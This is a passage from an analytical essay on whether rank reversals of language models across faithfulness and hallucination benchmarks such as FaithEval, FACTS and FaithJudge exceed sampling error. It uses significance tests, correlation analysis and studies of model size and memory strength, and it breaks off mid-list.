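A rank reversal counts only if the difference between the two models exceeds sampling error on both tests. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) turn this requirement into a formal test in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*. They study language models that score the work of other AI systems, and ask whether the order of these judges' average scores depends on the language of the prompt. Six models scored the same 55 software tasks in eight languages.

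For each pair of models, the researchers ran a one-sided test in one language and the opposite test in another, and accepted a reversal only if both were significant. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Seven of the 15 pairs passed. In the strongest case, GPT-4o's scores averaged 35.63 points above GPT-5.4's in English and 11.25 points below them in Spanish, on a scale of 0 to 100.

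Mahmood and colleagues also corrected for testing 15 pairs of models, but not for choosing which languages to test. For each pair, they searched 28 combinations of two languages and tested the one with the largest reversal. The weaker of the seven results may therefore be less certain than they look. The GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 result has a corrected p-value of about one in ten million, so it would survive a much stricter correction. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing a model can change whether a reversal appears in the pool.

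FaithEval has only one original and one counterfactual task, so it involves no such search, and the published scores are enough to test some pairs. The ten models ranked ninth or lower on the original task all scored below 90%, at least 6.3 points behind GPT-4o. On the counterfactual task, all ten beat GPT-4o by at least 8.2 points. By our calculation, both differences are significant for all ten models, even after correcting for all 153 possible pairs. At least ten of the 103 reversals, including the one between Mistral-7B and GPT-4o, are therefore more than sampling noise.

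To confirm a reversal in most other pairs, a reader would need closed-book scores that the text of the paper does not give. For example, Phi-3-medium ranks sixth on the original task and Phi-3-mini eighth, while Phi-3-mini leads by 14.9 points on the counterfactual task. That lead is decisive, but the two models' closed-book scores may be practically tied, in which case there is no reversal.

### Using the answers to each question

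Item-level answers allow a more sensitive test than total scores do. When two models take the same questions, those that both get right or both get wrong carry no information about which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the rest. If model A alone is right on b questions and model B alone is right on c,

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

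Whether a 3-point difference on 1,000 questions is significant depends on how many questions only one of the two models gets right. If one hypothetical model alone is right on 60 questions and the other alone on 30, z is 3.2 and the difference is very unlikely to be chance. If the counts are 240 and 210, z is only 1.4. Phi-3-mini's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet amounts to about 18 questions. It would be significant only if the two models disagreed on at most 84 of the 1,000 questions (our calculation), which would be unusually close agreement for models that each miss about a quarter of them.

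Counting questions also shows when there is very little evidence for a reversal. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) reworded mathematical theorems in eight ways and asked nine models whether each statement was true. One type of rewording swapped the two sides of a comparison, so that "√x ≥ 0" became "0 ≤ √x". GPT-4o made no errors on it and tied for first place, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came seventh with an error rate of 16.7%. Another type replaced a term with its definition. Sonnet came third on that type with an error rate of 6%, and GPT-4o came seventh with 10%.

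The smallest types of rewording had only 24 and 26 items. An error rate of 16.7% on 24 items is four errors, and four against none gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.06. By our calculation, error rates of 10% and 6% on 50 theorems are five errors and three. With so few errors, this reversal would fail the test that Mahmood and colleagues use. Thomas and Thomas advise caution about the most extreme cases and treat the reversals as a qualitative sign that rankings depend on the type of rewording.

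In another example, they found four faulty rewordings among the 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, an existing mathematics benchmark. Removing the four moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth in a panel of four models, because it had been earning points on the faulty items while the others lost points.

Testing all 153 pairs in a table at the 5% level would produce about eight significant results even if all the models were equally good. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one such false result. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Mahmood and colleagues use, is more lenient and limits the expected share of false results among those declared significant. A reader who chose one pair in advance needs neither correction, but a reader who picks out the largest rise after seeing the table needs one, having in effect compared all the models.

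To put intervals on ranks and rank differences directly, a tester can use the bootstrap:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, keep the results of all the models on both tasks together.
3. Recompute both rankings, the rank differences and τ.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the middle 95% of each result.

Keeping each question's results together accounts for some questions being hard for every model. The method can give intervals that are too narrow where models are nearly tied, so the pairwise intervals above are safer for models with close FaithEval scores.

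### How much agreement to expect from a repeat

Two versions of the same test would not give τ = 1, because sampling error alone would change the order of some models. So a low τ between two different tests means little unless the reader knows what τ two versions of the same test would give.

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) use this ceiling in *BenchBrowser*, a tool that searches more than 20 collections of test questions for items relevant to a stated use. They rank eight models on the items it finds and on an established test for the same use. To calculate the ceiling, they draw 50 random subsets of the established test, each the same size as the set of items found, and average the τ between each subset's ranking and the full test's. They count the disagreement between the found items and the established test as real only if the τ between their rankings is below this ceiling.

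The shortfall was small for some uses, but for others the rankings partly inverted. The models that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism came close to last on text-completion items about it. Diddee and colleagues attribute many of these inversions to changes in question format or scoring, which also differ between FaithEval's two tasks. Their ceiling is slightly too high because each subset is part of the full test it is compared with. With eight models, reversing the order of one pair also changes τ by 0.07 (our calculation), so a small shortfall is weak evidence of a real change in rank.

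FaithEval's published scores imply a rough ceiling on how closely its counterfactual ranking could be reproduced. If those scores were the models' true rates and their errors were independent, two fresh sets of 1,000 items would order about nine or ten of the 153 model pairs differently, for a τ of about 0.88 (our calculation). Noise in the closed-book scores would reverse about 14 more pairs if it completely scrambled the order of eight models above 90%. The total would still be around 24, whereas FaithEval has 103 reversed pairs between its two rankings. Sampling error therefore cannot account for the difference between the rankings, even if the evidence that they run in opposite directions is weak.

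Resampling questions leaves out another source of noise, because each FaithEval item uses one randomly chosen option and one generated passage. Different models might score higher in a second round with new options and new passages, but Ming and colleagues don't report one. They did test the models with some randomness in word choice, instead of always taking the most probable word. Scores rose slightly for every model, and the large gap between the tasks remained.

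Frank and Afli (2026) ran this kind of control in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*. They study embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a search program can compare them. They had a language model paraphrase, lengthen, shorten or translate the test texts, and ran the process three times with different random choices. On English data, the average τ between the rankings on original and rewritten texts was 0.56. For every type of rewriting, the rankings from the three runs agreed with one another better than that, so random variation in the rewriting was not the main reason for the changes in order.

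The size of the effect depended on the type of change. For English texts, τ was 0.80 after translation into another language and back, but averaged 0.37 for changes that left the text in a different language. Frank and Afli also split their datasets at random into halves 1,000 times and compared the models' robustness rankings between halves. The median ρ was between 0.80 and 0.96, which suggests that the rankings reflect the models rather than the choice of datasets. Nobody has published a comparable check for FaithEval's rank differences.

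### Alterations that leave the order alone

Altering a test can lower most models' scores with little change in their ranking. Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five paraphrases of each question, then compared the models' ranking on the original wording with their ranking by median accuracy on random mixtures of the versions. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was above 0.9 on all six collections of questions, although accuracy fell for most models. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam-style questions, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on the mixtures.

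| Study | What changed | Models | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | Wording of the question | 34 | Above 0.9 |
| Frank and Afli, multilingual data | Wording, length or language of the text | 9 | 0.76 on average |
| Frank and Afli, English data | Wording, length or language of the text | 11 | 0.56 on average |
| Thomas and Thomas, 50 theorems | One type of rewording against another | 9 | 0.06 to 0.84 |
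| Ming and colleagues, counterfactual test | False passage added, different answer scored as correct | 18 | −0.35 (our calculation) |

These values are not strictly comparable, because they come from different pools of models. On ARC-Challenge, the models that Lunardi and colleagues tested range from 94% down to 22%, which is no better than guessing among four options. A ranking of models that far apart is hard to change. Thomas and Thomas compared nine models whose overall accuracies lie between 86.0% and 96.4%, so a few answers can reorder them. FaithEval's value still stands out as the only negative one, and FaithEval is the only comparison here in which the correct answer changes.

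### Plotting the scores

A scatterplot avoids much of the distortion that ranks introduce. Each model is a point, with its original accuracy on the horizontal axis and its altered-task accuracy on the vertical axis. Models with similar scores appear close together, and adding a model doesn't move the other points.

A line fitted through the points gives the altered-task accuracy that is typical for a given original accuracy. Taori and colleagues (2020), who studied image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a model's distance above or below such a line its effective robustness:

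effective robustness = actual accuracy on the altered test − accuracy predicted from the original test

If the line predicts a score of 62% for a hypothetical model and the model scores 74%, its effective robustness is +12 points. A model's effective robustness is positive only if it does better than others with similar original scores, so using this measure also removes much of the regression to the mean. The line still depends on the models used to fit it, so testers should choose those models in advance and report them.

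For FaithEval, the line can also help separate how a model treats the passage from how much it knows. If all models followed passages at one shared rate on questions they knew and another on questions they didn't, differences in knowledge alone would place them along a straight line sloping downward. A model's distance from that line would then reflect how it treats the passage.

The word "robustness" can mislead here, however, because a point above the line on the counterfactual task represents a model that gives the planted false answer more often than its closed-book accuracy would predict. In image classification, such a point represents a better classifier, since the right label stays the same when the photograph changes.

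## Checking whether the order holds on other tests

If Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B rose on the counterfactual test because they generally follow the documents they are given, they should also rank high on other tests of context faithfulness. Ming and colleagues ran the same models on FaithEval's other two tests. Phi-3-mini comes last on both, and Mistral-7B comes thirteenth on one and fourteenth on the other.

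### FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent tests

Both tests draw on ten existing question-answering collections, which range from news reports and biomedical questions to school textbooks and trivia. GPT-4o edited the passages, removing the evidence for the unanswerable test and adding a conflicting answer for the inconsistent test. Human checkers agreed on more than 98% of the unanswerable items, and about 2,400 went into the test. The inconsistent test has about 1,500 items, 150 from each collection.

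Neither test offers answer options, and both add a sentence to the usual instruction. In the unanswerable test, this sentence tells the model to reply "unknown" if the context doesn't contain the information, and in the inconsistent test, to reply "conflict" if the context contains conflicting information or several answers. Both sentences therefore specify which defect to look for and which word to use, while the counterfactual test includes no such warning.

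Even with the warning, every model scored 13.6 to 68.4 points lower on the unanswerable passages than on the intact ones. Phi-3-medium fell the most, from 75.8% on the intact passages, close to the best model's 80.1%, to 7.4% on the unanswerable ones. Scores on the inconsistent test were much more spread out, with three models above 85% and the rest at or below 57%.

The table below compares the three altered-task rankings, using strict matching for the last two. The published unanswerable ranks run to 19 but skip 15, so we moved the last four models up one place, which matches their scores. The published scores for the inconsistent test list Mixtral-8x7B where the rank table has Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B ranks fourteenth, which implies a score between its neighbours' 14.4% and 23.7%.

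| Model | Rank, counterfactual | Rank, unanswerable | Rank, inconsistent | Unanswerable accuracy (%) | Inconsistent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 18 | 18 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 1 | 1 | 62.1 | 94.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 13 | 14 | 29.0 | 14.4 to 23.7 |
| Command R+ | 4 | 10 | 6 | 39.6 | 51.1 |
| Command R | 5 | 9 | 8 | 40.1 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 11 | 10 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
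| Phi-3.5-mini | 7 | 16 | 16 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 12 | 13 | 30.1 | 23.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 9 | 17 | 17 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 10 | 7 | 9 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 11 | 14 | 7 | 28.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 15 | 15 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 13 | 3 | 12 | 54.6 | 24.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14 | 5 | 11 | 50.3 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15 | 6 | 5 | 47.9 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 4 | 4 | 52.3 | 57.0 |
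| GPT-4o | 17 | 2 | 2 | 59.7 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18 | 8 | 3 | 46.8 | 85.5 |

Phi-3-mini leads GPT-4o by 28.2 points on the counterfactual test but trails it by 53.4 points on the unanswerable test and 90.6 on the inconsistent one (our calculation). On the unanswerable test, Phi-3-mini ranks last on seven of the ten collections and never above sixteenth (our count), so no single unusual collection explains its low score there.

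Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model in the top three on all three tests. It leads GPT-4o by 2.4 points on the unanswerable test and 1.2 points on the inconsistent test, but by our calculation both leads are within the margin of error, so the two models are practically tied there.

### How far the rankings agree

Spearman's ρ summarizes the table and is calculated from the rank differences as before. The last two columns below show whether the result depends on a few related models.

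| Pair of tests | All 18 models | Without the three Phi models | Without the OpenAI and Meta models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable and inconsistent | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Counterfactual and unanswerable | −0.43 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Counterfactual and inconsistent | −0.38 | −0.26 | −0.03 |

*All values are our calculations from the published ranks.*

The correlation between the unanswerable and inconsistent tests is strong, and it remains so in both smaller pools. Even if the 18 models carried only as much information as seven independent ones, a ρ of 0.78 would have a p-value of about 0.04 (our calculation). The two negative correlations are weaker, with p-values of about 0.07 and 0.12 even when all 18 models are treated as independent, and both shrink when either group of models is removed. The data therefore don't establish that models good at the counterfactual test are bad at the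 other two. But a general trait of faithfulness should produce clearly positive correlations between the counterfactual test and the other two, and there is no sign of them.

Comparing each altered task with its own original task gives similar results. The correlation is 0.25 for the unanswerable test and 0.60 for the inconsistent test, compared with the −0.44 already given for the counterfactual test (our calculation). On the inconsistent test, models that read the intact passages better also tend to be better at reporting a conflict. The counterfactual test is the only one with a negative correlation and the only one whose original task supplies no passage.

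The original rankings are an unreliable baseline, though. The unanswerable and inconsistent tests both use intact passages from the same ten collections as their original task, so their original rankings should be nearly the same. They agree at only 0.61 (our calculation). GPT-4o ranks tenth on the unanswerable test's original task and second on the inconsistent test's, and Llama-3-70B ranks sixteenth and seventh. Ming and colleagues don't explain the difference. The tests kept different items, and close scores probably contribute, since the top four models on the unanswerable test's original task are within 4.3 points of one another. GPT-4o's published rise of eight places on the unanswerable test would disappear if the inconsistent test's original ranking were the baseline.

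### Accepting a passage and noticing its defects

The three tests reward different behaviour. A model that always gave whichever answer the passage came closest to supporting would score near 100% on the counterfactual test and near zero on the other two. Phi-3-mini's scores of 75.7%, 6.3% and 2.6% follow much the same pattern.

GPT-4o's scores of 47.5%, 59.7% and 93.2% suggest that it checks what it is given. But a model can examine evidence and still accept a false passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the planted answer on 73.9% of the counterfactual items and reported 94.4% of the conflicts.

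Context faithfulness covers all three situations, so a ranking on it should count all three tests. Ming and colleagues combine them in a summary chart of the best model from each developer. On an equally weighted average of the three scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first (76.8%), GPT-4o second (66.8%), and Phi-3-mini seventeenth (28.2%). Mistral-7B ranks thirteenth or fourteenth, depending on its unpublished score on the inconsistent-context test (our calculation).

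Equal weights are arbitrary, since a developer whose documents rarely conflict has little use for the inconsistent test. But the weights would have to be quite lopsided to put Phi-3-mini or Mistral-7B ahead of GPT-4o. If the other two tests share the remaining weight equally, the counterfactual test would need at least 72% of the weight to put Phi-3-mini ahead and about two thirds to put Mistral-7B ahead (our calculation).

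A model could also do well on the inconsistent test by replying "conflict" to everything. Ming and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same instruction with normal passages. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85% to 83% and Claude's from 90% to 85%, drops too small for either model to be reporting conflicts everywhere. Ming and colleagues don't report this check for the other 16 models.

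Part of the agreement between the unanswerable and inconsistent tests may come from their shared format. Both use open-ended questions from the same collections and require the model to follow a conditional instruction and produce a particular word. A model that follows such instructions poorly would fail both tests even if it detected the defects. The Phi models' scores stay low even under looser matching, so wording alone can't explain them. A counterfactual test with open-ended questions would show how much the format matters.

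### Newer models and longer answers

FaithEval scores for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Long and colleagues, writing in October 2025, still compared their models with the results from 2024. It is therefore unclear whether the reversal on counterfactual contexts persists among current models.

The nearest substitute is Google's FACTS suite, which tests recent models on stored knowledge and on their use of a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the document part, FACTS Grounding, with 1,719 examples. Each contains a document, a user's request, and an instruction to rely only on the document. The model must write a long response, such as a summary or an explanation. Judge models assess whether the response adequately addresses the request and whether the document supports the response.

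FACTS Grounding uses documents that have not been falsified, so they never conflict with the facts. It mostly detects unsupported material that a model adds to its answer. This failure is common in retrieval systems, and none of FaithEval's three tests measures it directly.

Google DeepMind (2025) later added three tests, including a closed-book test called FACTS Parametric. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, holds the private questions and runs the models. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The team kept the test hard by removing every question that any of five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had answered correctly.

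Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report both scores for 15 models. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Rank, closed-book | Rank, grounding | Closed-book accuracy (%) | Grounding accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 4 | 76.4 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 1 | 63.2 | 74.2 |
| o3 | 4 | 14 | 57.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 3 | 55.8 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 30.7 | 69.9 |
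| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5 | 30.6 | 62.1 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 15 | 20.5 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 7 | 16.0 | 58.3 |

*The ranks are our calculation from the published scores.*

Individual reversals are easy to find here too. OpenAI's o3 scores 41.1 points higher than GPT-5 mini on the closed-book test but 22.1 points lower on grounding. Both gaps far exceed the published margins of error, which are roughly 2 points per score. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scores higher than its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on grounding, but considerably lower on the closed-book test.

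Across all 15 models, however, the rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.28 (our calculation). With so few models, this is indistinguishable from zero, but it is not negative. Among these models, stored knowledge is a poor predictor of how well a model keeps to an accurate document. This differs from the FaithEval pattern, but the comparison is loose because the two FACTS tests use different questions and neither uses counterfactual documents.

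GPT-5 mini's closed-book rank is also hard to interpret, because the model declined to answer 67.6% of the questions and FACTS Parametric gives no credit for declining. It was right on 49.6% of the questions it attempted, the seventh-highest rate among the 15 models. A low closed-book score can therefore reflect declined questions as well as missing knowledge. This is less of a problem on a multiple-choice test like ARC-Challenge.

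In March 2026, different models still led the two tests. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI leaderboards, reported that GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the closed-book test with 78.93%.

### Hallucination leaderboards

Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has run a public leaderboard since 2023. The company gives models documents to summarize and reports each model's hallucination rate, the share of its summaries that contain unsupported material. HHEM, a model Vectara trained to detect such material, scores the summaries.

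In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) say they built a second system, FaithJudge, because of the limits of such detectors. It uses a general language model as the judge and shows it examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. Its leaderboard covers question answering and converting data into text as well as summarization.

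The project's *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists 12 models, with hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. A later version of GPT-4o than the one in FaithEval comes eighth with 15.85%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes ninth with 16.05%. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came first or second on all three altered tasks in FaithEval. Because the versions differ, the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that a good FaithEval result carries over to summaries and longer answers. The poster doesn't include Mistral-7B or any Phi model, so it doesn't show how those would do.

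Vectara has since replaced its original documents with a larger and harder set, meant to separate models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Generative AI Hallucination Tracker Reaches New Milestone*, an undated article from the certification company AI CERTS, reports that the new set contains about 7,700 long articles on law, medicine, finance and other fields. It gives hallucination rates of 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much lighter model that led the table at the time.

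If those figures are right, the less capable model appears more faithful, as in the FaithEval result. In summarization, this may simply be because a short summary that stays close to the source's wording has fewer places for unsupported claims than a fuller one that connects and interprets points. On FACTS Grounding, which also requires an adequate response, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro tie, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beats both.

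All of these rankings depend on automatic judges, which often disagree with people. Some cases are hard for people too, such as when a response adds a detail that isn't in the source but that any reader would accept as harmless. Cheng and colleagues measured the disagreement for another part of their suite, where a judge checks answers about images for contradictions. The judge flagged 78.3% of the responses in which human annotators had found a contradiction and passed 82.3% of the rest. Annotators had found a contradiction in only 63.4% of the responses it flagged.

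Errors of this size compress the differences between models. If a judge makes the same kinds of error on every model, then

measured gap = true gap × (share of faulty responses caught + share of sound responses passed − 1)

With the two shares above, the multiplier is about 0.61, so a true difference of 3 points between two hypothetical models would appear as 1.8 points (our calculation). With enough responses, the order would stay the same. It could reverse if the judge were more likely to flag one model's style than the other's, which is a real risk when their responses differ in length and phrasing. Gaps like the 0.2 points between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the FaithJudge poster are too small to interpret.

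### Tests of counterfactual reasoning

Another family of tests also uses counterfactual premises but labels them as hypothetical, and the model has to reason about what would follow if they were true. One might expect a model that does well on one of these tests to do well on the others and on FaithEval's counterfactual passages.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, compared six frontier models on three of these tests. Their own, WhatIfBench, has 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The questions have no single correct answer, so an automatic judge assesses whether each causal step in the response is supported by the text and whether the response covers the points in a rubric. The second, IfQA, has short questions with a counterfactual assumption and a reference answer. The third, CounterBench, consists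 of formal problems about specified causes and effects.

| Model | Rank, WhatIfBench | Rank, IfQA | Rank, CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| **Correlation with a general capability index** | **0.94** | **0.09** | **0.37** |

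The index in the last row is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. WhatIfBench ranks the models in almost the same order as the index, while IfQA's ranking seems unrelated to it. Wang and colleagues infer that the tests measure complementary capabilities.

Six models are too few to show this, though it may be true. With six, a correlation of 0.94 means that two neighbouring models have swapped places, and the 95% interval around 0.09 runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.8 (our calculation). The IfQA scores also range only from 89.71% to 93.00%. All six scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 700, and if the test has 700 questions, the margin of error for a difference between two models is about 3 points (our calculation). The first and last models are barely distinguishable, so the IfQA ranking could be largely noise, and a noisy ranking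 would correlate weakly with any index.

The choice of judge is less likely to explain the high correlation for WhatIfBench. Wang and colleagues judged with GPT-5.4, which might have favoured GPT-5.5, but Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the six models in the same order. However, the close agreement with a general index suggests that WhatIfBench largely measures general ability, in which case it adds little information about how a model treats false premises.

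One of Wang and colleagues' diagnostic measures comes closer to context faithfulness. They checked each model's weak responses, those scoring below 60, for premise drift, meaning departures from the counterfactual assumption. They found it in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak responses and in 30% to 39% of the other models'. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score and, at least among weak responses, stayed within the false premise most often, whereas GPT-4o had been among the worst models on FaithEval's counterfactual passages. The two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks, and they also present false premises differently. WhatIfBench presents its premises as hypothetical, while a FaithEval passage presents magnetic wood as established fact.

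## Tracing the reversal to model size and stored knowledge

Ming and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to model size. A plausible explanation is that larger models store more facts, and store them more firmly, so they are less likely to follow a passage that contradicts what they have learned. Experiments within individual models support this mechanism, but size alone is a poor guide to which of two models will follow a passage.

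### Why larger models lead on ordinary questions

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A model with more parameters can retain more of its training text, including facts that appear only rarely. It can also do more computation for each word, which helps with questions that require applying a principle to a new case, as many in ARC-Challenge do.

FaithEval includes seven pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same developer and product line. By our count, the larger model ranks higher on the original task in all seven. Between closely related models, the larger one usually stores more knowledge, but size is not the only influence, since Phi-3-mini ranks above the much larger Command R+.

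### How a strong answer can lower a counterfactual score

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Each additional point makes a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to another. Without a passage, a model that knows the answer scores the true option above the planted one. Call this difference the stored lead. The passage then raises the planted option relative to the true one by some amount, which we can call its push:

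lead of the true answer with the passage = stored lead − push

A model gives the planted answer when the push is larger than the stored lead. Suppose a passage has a push of 4 points on two models. The model with a stored lead of 2 switches to the planted answer, while the model with a stored lead of 6 keeps the true one, even though the passage moved both equally.

More knowledge can also weaken a passage's influence on a model's answer. Besides the answer to the question, a model may have stored many facts about density, iron and lodestones that contradict the passage about magnetic wood. It may then give less weight to a text with so many apparent errors.

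Both effects concern how a model resolves conflicts. There is also the known-answer confound, which concerns how many conflicts the model encounters.

### Size within FaithEval's model families

Comparing models from the same family removes some differences in training data and method. The table shows the larger model's score minus the smaller model's on each altered task, so a negative value means the smaller model did better.

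| Family (sizes in billions) | Counterfactual | Unanswerable | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8 and 70) | −6.0 | +17.5 | +19.2 |
| Llama-3.1 (8 and 70) | −13.3 | +10.3 | +19.1 |
| Phi-3 (3.8 and 14) | −14.9 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Mistral (7 and 12) | −15.5 | −1.0 | +26.5 to +35.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o (unknown) | −3.4 | +7.4 | +36.2 |
| Gemma-2 (9 and 27) | 0.0 | +4.3 | −2.2 |
| Command R and R+ (35 and 104) | +4.3 | −0.5 | +6.8 |

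*Differences in percentage points (our calculation from the published scores, with strict matching for the last two tests).*

The smaller model ranks higher on the counterfactual task in five of the seven pairs. The exceptions are Gemma-2, where the two scores are equal to one decimal place, and Command R. If size made no difference, the smaller model would still rank higher in at least five of the seven pairs about 23% of the time (our calculation). The gap between the GPT-4o pair's scores is also within the margin of error.

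Two of the five pairs are weak comparisons for other reasons. Mistral-Nemo belongs to a later generation than Mistral-7B, so the two differ in more than size. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, and the name "mini" only suggests that one is smaller. That leaves Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Phi-3 as clear cases, and the two Llama pairs are both from Meta.

Across all 13 models of known size, the rank correlation between size and counterfactual accuracy is −0.40 (p ≈ 0.18, our calculation). Size may have a real effect, but 13 models are too few to establish a rule.

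The other two columns mostly show the opposite pattern. The larger model does better in five of seven pairs on the unanswerable test and in six of seven on the inconsistent test, although several of the gaps are tiny. Ming and colleagues also note that size helps within the Llama and Gemma families on unanswerable contexts. Larger models in these families are therefore better at noticing when a document lacks an answer or contradicts another, so they aren't generally worse at using documents. This fits the idea that they also notice more of the errors in a false passage.

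### Firmly held answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured how firmly a model holds each answer and then tested whether firmness makes it resist the context. They had ChatGPT write seven paraphrases of each question, put all seven to the model without context, and grouped the answers that agreed. They call the result memory strength:

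memory strength = Σ (share of answers in a group) × ln(share of answers in that group)

If all seven answers agree, memory strength is 0, the maximum. By our calculation, it falls to −0.41 if one answer differs and to −1.95 if all seven differ from each other. As an example of disagreement, Llama-2-7B usually named Mark Lowry as the singer of "Mary Did You Know", but named Brandy Clark in response to one paraphrase.

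For questions from Natural Questions, which mostly covers well-known subjects, the team built the conflict from each model's own answer. If a model's answer was that a television season had 23 episodes, they changed the number to 15 and wrote one sentence supporting the change. They discarded altered answers that matched any answer the model had given to the paraphrases. The model then chose between its own answer, the altered answer and "uncertain". Every item was therefore a real conflict for the model being tested, which FaithEval can't guarantee.

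They also used PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. All six models held their answers less firmly there.

| Model | Kept own answer (%) | Took the altered answer (%) | Chose "uncertain" (%) | Kept own answer, PopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.4 | 59.9 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| ChatGPT | 19.5 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.2 | 92.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
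| Llama-2-70B | 3.1 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.0 | 56.4 | 41.6 | 0.7 |

*The first three columns of results are for Natural Questions.*

Each model kept its own answer more often on questions where its memory was stronger. GPT-4 also kept its own answer nearly four times as often on the well-known subjects as on the obscure ones. This is good evidence that a model is more likely to keep an answer when its stored knowledge favors that answer by a wider margin. ARC-Challenge covers widely taught school science, so strong models probably have very strong memories of many of its answers.

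Memory strength explains much less about the differences between models. Llama-3.2-3B had the weakest memory of the six models but was second only to GPT-4 in keeping its own answers. Claude 3.5 had a strong memory but almost never kept its own answers. Li and colleagues conclude that counting retained answers is a fair way to compare faithfulness across models only if the measure also takes memory strength into account.

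Claude 3.5 often chose "uncertain" instead. FaithEval's counterfactual task doesn't offer that option, which may partly explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed second there.

The two Llama-2 models are evidence against the size explanation, since the 70-billion-parameter model kept its own answer less often than the 7-billion one on Natural Questions. However, these results come from a version that listed the model's own answer first, and the order of the options affects the comparison. When Li and colleagues listed the altered answer first, Llama-2-7B kept its own answer on 59.4% of PopQA questions instead of 0.4%, so it evidently tends to pick the second option. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion model then kept its own answer 22.3% of the time and the 70-billion model 19.1%, a smaller gap than before. GPT-4 stayed near 50% on Natural Questions in either order.

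A model that keeps its original answer hasn't always rejected the evidence. In one example, the supplied sentence credits Michigan State with the most Big Ten football championships. The model chose Ohio State, then explained that Michigan State held the record and that Ohio State was therefore the correct answer. Li and colleagues suspect a reasoning failure.

The way the evidence is written also affects how often a model keeps its stored answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 kept its own answer 50.0% of the time after one sentence supporting a different answer, 17.3% after the same sentence three times, and 11.3% after the sentence and two paraphrases of it. After three sentences with invented supporting details, it still kept its answer 39.9% of the time. FaithEval's passages are closer to this last kind, with one or a few sentences of evidence among other material. Passages that restated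 the false claim several times might have produced a smaller reversal, even with the same stored knowledge.

### How the pull of a false statement changes with size

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied two public series of models, with seven Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters and six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion. Comparing models within one series isolates the effect of size better than comparing products from different developers.

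The models had to complete factual statements such as "The capital of Germany is". The researchers put a short context in front of each statement and measured how much it raised the logit of a wrong word that the context contained. They used four kinds of context:

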